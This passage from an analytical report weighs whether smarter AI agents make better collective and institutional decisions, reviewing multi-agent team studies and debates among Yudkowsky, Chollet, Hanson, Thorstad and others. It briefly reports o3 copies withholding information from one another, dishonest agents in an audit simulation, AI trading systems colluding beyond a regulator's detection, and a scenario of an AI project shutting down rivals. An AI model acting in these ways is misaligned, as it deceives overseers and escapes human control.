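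Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared teams in the nine studies with a single agent that made one attempt and with a single agent that took a vote over several attempts. Among the cases where both comparisons were possible, teams beat the single attempt in 123, but in 53 of these the team did not beat the vote. Many of those 53 teams had led the single attempt by a margin small enough to be chance. Six of the nine studies also set out to question the value of teams, so the audit can't be used to estimate how often teams help in general.

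Kim and colleagues controlled computing budgets more carefully than most, giving single agents and teams the same maximum number of steps in total, but the teams still processed between 1.6 and 6 times as much text. The teams did worse than single agents in Minecraft despite using more computing, which makes that result more convincing. Their large gains in financial analysis are harder to interpret, because some of them may be due to the additional computing.

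Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also points out that some of the comparisons are fragile. Kim and colleagues tested each model on only 20 software repair problems, so one more success changes a model's score by five points. Teams with a coordinator scored 1.7 points lower than single agents on average, but the same teams come out slightly ahead on a log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for success rates. One weak model's success rate rose from 5 to 35 per cent with a coordinator, and the log-odds scale gives more weight to a rise from such a low level than to an equal rise from 50 per cent.

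### The effective size of a team

More than a century ago, the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann found that people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Bertalanič and Fortuna reported a similar loss in teams of AI agents in their June 2026 paper on a team's effective size, *The Ringelmann effect in multi-agent LLM systems*.

Shared errors are one likely cause. By the formula for correlated opinions given earlier, five agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Discussion can also make a group less accurate. If five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If they then copy randomly chosen colleagues until they all agree, the group is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single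 agent.

Real agents don't copy at random, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi saw something similar on a set of difficult exam questions. Five agents who debated ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five agents who answered separately. The agents' agreement would have given anyone reading the result of the debate good reason to trust it.

### From puzzles to institutions

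Newer agents may need less help to work together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that large numbers of agents had coordinated without anyone arranging it. Most of the experiments above used much weaker models, so their results may not hold for the best current ones.

The experiments also differed from the work of real institutions. Nearly all the tasks had a right answer that the researchers knew, the groups had no history, and software enforced the rules perfectly. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that fixed communication protocols are too rigid for the variety of situations agents will meet in the real world. Han could design a standard form for the clue cards because every clue took one of a few known shapes. A vaccine agency cannot design a form with a box for every observation that might turn out to matter, so a doctor who notices something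 unexpected will have nowhere to write it down.

The size of an effect in such an experiment means little outside it, since Han could have made the 58-point gap larger or smaller by dealing the clue cards differently. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The clue-card result refutes the claim that more capable members can always make up for poor organisation, and Claude's results on the other three tasks refute the claim that organisation always helps.

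To learn which case is more common, researchers could give AI agents the files from an agency's past decisions, divided the way they had been among its departments. They could then vary the model and the rules separately and score the decisions against what the agency learned later. If a better model caught most of the mistakes from the same divided files, the officials had probably lacked skill or time. If it caught them only when it could read every department's files, the agency had already had the information but failed to bring it together.

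## Could far greater intelligence remove the limits themselves?

Nearly every study and model so far looks at what happens when an institution's members are smarter but its rules stay the same. But people designed those rules, and smarter people could design better ones.

Instant analysis saves three weeks of the vaccine agency's ten-week timetable. Suppose the other seven consist of four for a consultation that the law requires, two of waiting for missing records and one for the director's approval. If the staff also apply their intelligence to the timetable, they can save three more weeks by having the manufacturer check its file before submitting it and letting the director read drafts during the consultation. Anyone who measured the value of intelligence with the timetable fixed would count only three of the six weeks saved.

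Garbled orders and badly designed bonuses are also problems that somebody could solve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that an intelligent agent tries to get around whatever is holding it back, unlike the uranium bricks in a reactor, which don't push out the rod that absorbs their neutrons. If slow equipment limits research, faster equipment becomes the best investment, so effort moves there. He also believes thinking time is the bottleneck in most fields, because most laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep, while physicists use particle accelerators around the clock. This is only rough evidence, since cells keep growing in a closed laboratory.

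His argument depends on the limiting factor responding to effort, but one of his footnotes describes a case where it hardly does. Every meal needs a bun and a hot dog. Each bun takes 1 unit of work. The first hot dog takes 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, so nine meals take 9 + 45 = 54 units. If buns took no work, the cooks could put all 54 units into hot dogs, but ten hot dogs take 55, so they still couldn't make a tenth meal.

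Redesigning institutions also requires someone with the authority and the will to do it. A ruler who profits from bad institutions could use greater intelligence to protect them.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Comparing humans with chimpanzees is the closest thing we have to a test. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, yet only humans have courts, stock exchanges and spacecraft. Contracts let humans overcome some of the limits on chimpanzee groups, which a chimpanzee could not have predicted.

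Yudkowsky also points out that brains use a lot of energy. If extra thinking had stopped being useful to our ancestors, their brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work with less energy. Instead, brains grew over millions of years. But some of the benefit probably came from outwitting other humans, so larger brains need not have made groups decide better. Yudkowsky accepts that the growth seems to have ended, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

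He then raises a serious objection to his own comparison. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can pass on what they learn. Most of our advantage may therefore come from crossing a threshold in communication, which a species can do only once. Going from sharing nothing to sharing 1 per cent of what people know might matter more than going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. If so, minds far more intelligent than ours would not have as large an advantage over us as we have over chimpanzees.

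Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold. People still can't copy a skill from one brain to another or rewrite the way they think. His argument is plausible, but he concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute it.

The history of institutions gives more reason for caution. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and writing is only about 5,000 years old, so people with brains much like ours lived without written laws or accounts for about 98 per cent of that time. Intelligence made modern institutions possible, but they took a very long time to develop. Faster minds with better records might need far less time. Still, the chimpanzee comparison is much better evidence that today's limits are not permanent than that greater intelligence would remove them quickly.

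### Firms whose workers can be copied

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes what such a redesign might look like in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He assumes AI that can do nearly anything a person can, and argues that its main advantages over people would be collective.

A firm could copy its best engineer a million times, with all her tacit knowledge, or copy a whole team that works well together. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what each one learned. The copies would exchange their internal numerical states instead of sentences, so Patel expects almost no misunderstanding between them.

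If this worked, it would remove much of what makes large firms hard to run. Messages would no longer lose part of their meaning on the way up, and facts known to only one member would reach the others. In Imas and colleagues' model, such a firm might pass the coordination threshold beyond which there is no best size.

Patel also says that a firm of copies would have no principal-agent problem, the economists' term for workers pursuing goals other than their employer's. This is doubtful, because in Yadav and colleagues' imaginary company, copies of o3 withheld information from one another even though they lost nothing by sharing it. Better training might prevent this.

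Copies also share blind spots. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, a million copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as two independent opinions. A firm run as "the product of a single mind", in Patel's phrase, could flawlessly carry out a mistaken strategy in every department.

An owner could improve the firm's structure by trial and error, copying a successful firm, changing one rule and keeping whichever version did better. Human firms cannot be copied this way. But profits depend partly on luck, so the owner would need many comparable trials to avoid mistaking luck for a better structure.

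Patel gives his picture a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right, and thinks firms would still need markets to find out when their internal plans had gone wrong. He also expects the conflict of interest to move from inside the firm to its boardroom and get worse, because shareholders would know roughly what they know now while an AI chief executive would know everything about the firm.

### Can a central office learn what everyone knows?

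Patel's mega-Sundar would be the central planner that Hayek thought impossible. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig reconsider Hayek's argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They suggest that AI could make scattered knowledge easier to record and give a central office enough capacity to use it, which would favour more centralised decisions.

The economist Noah Smith gives an example of such knowledge in an essay republished by Asia Times. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines that are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody at Zeiss could fully explain how the company makes them, because hundreds of small tricks are spread among its employees, some of whom don't know they are using them.

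Smith imagines American companies that refine rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, trying to catch up with Chinese rivals that have four decades of experience. The American companies could record their workers with smart glasses and gloves and put sensors throughout their plants. AI would look for patterns in the recordings and suggest small changes to try. Many of the changes would fail, but the companies would keep the ones that worked.

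The centre would learn a lot this way if the recordings contain the useful knowledge and people don't distort it. The first condition is plausible for movements and temperatures, but less so for a buyer's sense that a supplier is in trouble, unless the signs appear in something the company records.

The second condition depends on what the centre does with the knowledge. A worker who expects to lose her job because of the recordings has a reason to hide her best tricks, just as Ahlstrom's factory managers had a reason to shape their figures. AI might detect that her output had fallen, but the ability to extract knowledge from honest workers would not by itself make workers honest.

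### How round can a ball get?

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of AI reasoning, has argued against the idea of runaway intelligence for years. In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that a mind is only one part of a larger system that includes its body, tools and culture. If brainpower were the decisive part, he reasoned, the cleverest people would already have taken over the world. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes and answers the essay.

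Yudkowsky answered that differences between people tell us little about minds outside the human range, because all humans have nearly the same kind of brain. The failure of even the cleverest chimpanzees to build a rocket didn't show that humans would fail too. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from the rules of Go and surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself. It is a counterexample to any general claim that one system can't quickly outdo what a civilisation has learned. But a health agency can't practise approving vaccines the way a Go program practises Go, by playing millions of games without anyone's permission and getting each result immediately.

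Chollet's other argument, from the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, is that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this. In MIRI's reply, he guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast, progress might be 50 times as fast.

Even a 50-fold gain would require everything except thinking to take no more than about 2 per cent of the time research takes today, by the arithmetic of the agency's timetable. If it took 10 per cent, the gain would stay below tenfold. Yudkowsky expects the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, so his estimate already assumes some redesign.

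Chollet made a different argument in tweets from March 2026, which Asia Times reproduces. He wrote that raising intelligence is less like making a tower taller than like "making the ball rounder", because a ball that is almost a perfect sphere can't get much rounder. He regards intelligence as a conversion ratio. The definition behind this, given in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, is how efficiently someone acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks.

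A ratio of this kind has a maximum, and the room for improvement depends on how close people already are to it. If people learn 80 per cent of what their experience could teach them, a perfect learner would get only a quarter more from the same experience, but if they learn 2 per cent, it would get 50 times as much. Chollet says that clever people are not quite at the limit, but the tweets contain no measurement of how far away they are.

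Chollet accepts that machines will also have greater speed and memory, though he thinks people can get much of this from tools such as computers and notes. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, these advantages are part of it, and his limit applies to something narrower. Smith suspects Chollet may be right about individual minds but still expects large gains, because AI can run in many copies and find patterns too complex for people to explain to one another. His example is language, which linguists never reduced to simple rules but AI learned to produce anyway. We don't know how many other subjects are like this.

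Smith also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is unavoidable. AI systems have since roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, which fits the prediction so far. The prediction would be wrong if the systems became clearly better than those forecasters.

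### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any one mind or firm would remove these limits for itself. He has disagreed with Yudkowsky about this since their debate began in 2008. By Yudkowsky's account, which he says Hanson has not confirmed, Hanson thinks progress comes from many innovations spread across the whole economy, so any single AI would contribute only a tiny part. Growth could still become extraordinarily fast. In 1998 Hanson predicted that the world economy would eventually double in between a month and a year.

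His view requires useful innovations to spread, and Yudkowsky gives examples both for and against this. China has grown faster than Australia partly because it could import techniques others had already developed. But the genes behind human intelligence never reached chimpanzees, so the gap between the species kept widening. Institutions fall between these two cases. A firm can copy a rival's published standard in a week, but Zeiss has kept its lead because nobody can write its methods down.

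The philosopher David Thorstad questions the growth itself in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, he thinks the claim that acceleration will be prolonged is extraordinary and needs very strong evidence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* adds that he thinks many of Bostrom's examples plausibly describe rapid improvement but aren't evidence that it will happen. Patel's essay could also be said to describe rapid improvement without giving evidence for it.

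Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that even a slow decline in the rate of improvement matters when it compounds. If every round of self-improvement makes an AI 10 per cent better, 50 rounds make it 117 times as good. If each round's percentage gain is only 95 per cent of the previous one's, 50 rounds make it six times as good, and further rounds would never make it much more than seven times as good.

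Thorstad's best-known evidence comes from computer chips. Researchers kept doubling the number of components on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one contributed far less.

However, a self-improving system would also add researchers. A common growth model writes the growth rate of a technology *A* as

*g* = *c* × *S*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>,

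where *S* is the number of researchers, λ is how strongly progress responds to more of them, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find and *c* is a constant. If better technology brings proportionally more researchers, as better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same computers, *S* grows with *A* and the growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

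When growth has been steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. Over about four decades, chips doubled about 21 times and the number of researchers doubled about four times, which gives a ratio of roughly five. So in this model, the figures that show ideas getting harder to find also imply that progress would have accelerated if better chips had supplied more researchers.

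This doesn't refute Thorstad, because falling returns are only one of his several reasons for doubt. Doubling a computer's components does not double its intelligence, and the formula leaves out the time experiments take. But to settle the question from falling returns per researcher, we would also need to know how fast the number of researchers would grow.

### How many researchers can work at once?

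The formula also assumes that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. Trammell (2026) rejects this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually several times.

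Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once. This limit depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing work and combining the results. Better simulators raise the limit because they let engineers test many changes at the same time.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 AI researchers and enough tools for 10,000 to work usefully. Each year, the number of researchers grows tenfold, while the number the tools can support doubles. After three years, the laboratory has 100,000 researchers and can use 80,000. After five, it has 10 million and can use 320,000, so about 97 per cent of them add nothing.

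Trammell distinguishes three possibilities for the period after AI takes over research. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the limit makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

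Which of these happens depends on a number that researchers have barely studied. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but automation could reverse this. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share all their records. But he thinks copies of today's AI researchers are too alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

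Yudkowsky agrees that human science gains surprisingly little from more scientists, and he thinks another decade is worth much more than additional people. One possible explanation is that discoveries have to build on one another, in which case AI researchers would face the same delays. He favours the explanation that bureaucracy, slow speech and years of schooling hold human scientists back, and AI researchers would avoid most of these obstacles. However, he says that the sociology of science isn't his field.

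Trammell proposes an experiment that could help decide between them. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. They would see at what group size additional agents began to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools changed that size. Output per agent fell when Yadav and colleagues doubled their groups, but those agents exchanged facts instead of doing research, and their tools stayed the same.

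### Minds that need institutions

All these arguments treat institutions as something that intelligence might improve or outgrow. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence was social to begin with. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how the accounts served the economy, so the accounting system was in a practical sense more intelligent than he was. They expect the next great increase in intelligence to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, not from a single huge mind.

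As part of their evidence, they report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through problems in something like a debate, with different viewpoints that question and correct one another. The models learned to reason this way when their trainers rewarded them only for correct answers, and strengthening this behavior made them more accurate.

The finding suggests that argument is useful, but it doesn't show that a model needs others to argue with, because one model can argue both sides. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, a single agent that saw all the facts did far better than five that had to discuss them.

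Evans and colleagues are more convincing about power. They want agents to have defined roles like those in a courtroom, where having someone act as judge matters more than who the judge is. A government might use one AI to check whether a company's hiring software discriminates, and a court might use another to check the government's AI. They argue that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. This would be a good reason for separate institutions even if one AI could make every decision better than a group, because that AI's goals might be wrong.

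But a role works only if whoever fills it is capable. In Han's simulation, audits restrained dishonest agents only if the auditors could tell whether a report was false. A judge who cannot follow the evidence is also a weak check, so institutions and minds would have to improve together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists better collective decision-making among the opportunities advanced AI could bring, but warns that people cannot always leave the preparations to later AI systems.

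In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to Evans and colleagues, the network scientist Petter Holme points out that groups also make their members stupider. He cites falling returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. Perhaps collective intelligence and collective stupidity now roughly cancel out, and AI agents trained on human knowledge would get stuck where we are.

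Holme offers this as a possibility and says nobody knows which account is right. Falling returns in science support it only weakly, since they could also mean the remaining problems are harder. But he is right in his main complaint that we can't use an analogy with human societies, which have produced both science and mass delusions, to predict which of these to expect from societies of AI agents. He would rather investigate what those societies do than keep arguing from the analogy.

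### When a small edge is enough

So far, this report has treated a better decision as valuable for what it achieves, but in markets, lawsuits and wars its value often depends on whether it is better than an opponent's.

Suppose two engineering firms compete for contracts that each bring a profit of £100 million. A customer scores their plans out of 100 and picks the higher-scoring one. Both firms average 90 points, and luck varies each score with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each firm wins half the time, so a bid is worth £50 million on average. Then one firm hires better engineers and averages 91. Its plans score only about 1 per cent higher, but it now wins 76 per cent of the time, so a bid is worth £76 million on average. An edge of a tenth of a point would add £2.8 million to the average value of a bid.

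If the second firm catches up, both are back to £50 million. Each had good reason to pay up to £26 million per bid for the extra point, but together they have gained nothing from it, while the customer gets a slightly better plan. Organisations may therefore keep buying intelligence long after it has stopped benefiting anyone else much, so high spending on it is poor evidence that decisions are getting better more broadly.

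Luck reduces the value of an edge. If luck shifted scores by 10 points instead of 1, the firm with the extra point would win only 52.8 per cent of contracts. That edge would still be very useful to a trader who makes many similar bets, since she would have about a 96 per cent chance of winning more than half of 1,000 bets. But a government deciding whether to fight one war can't rely on averages.

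A lead can also grow. In Yudkowsky's most abrupt scenario, an AI project with a seven-day lead improves so quickly that it can shut down its competitors before they catch up. This requires very steep gains at the right moment and innovations that rivals can't copy. If innovations spread as Hanson expects, the lead shrinks.

Public institutions have opponents too. Evans and colleagues give the example of the American financial regulator, which uses business graduates and spreadsheets to try to detect collusion between AI trading systems. Even if its staff and procedures are as good as they were ten years ago, it will catch less collusion if the trading systems have improved.
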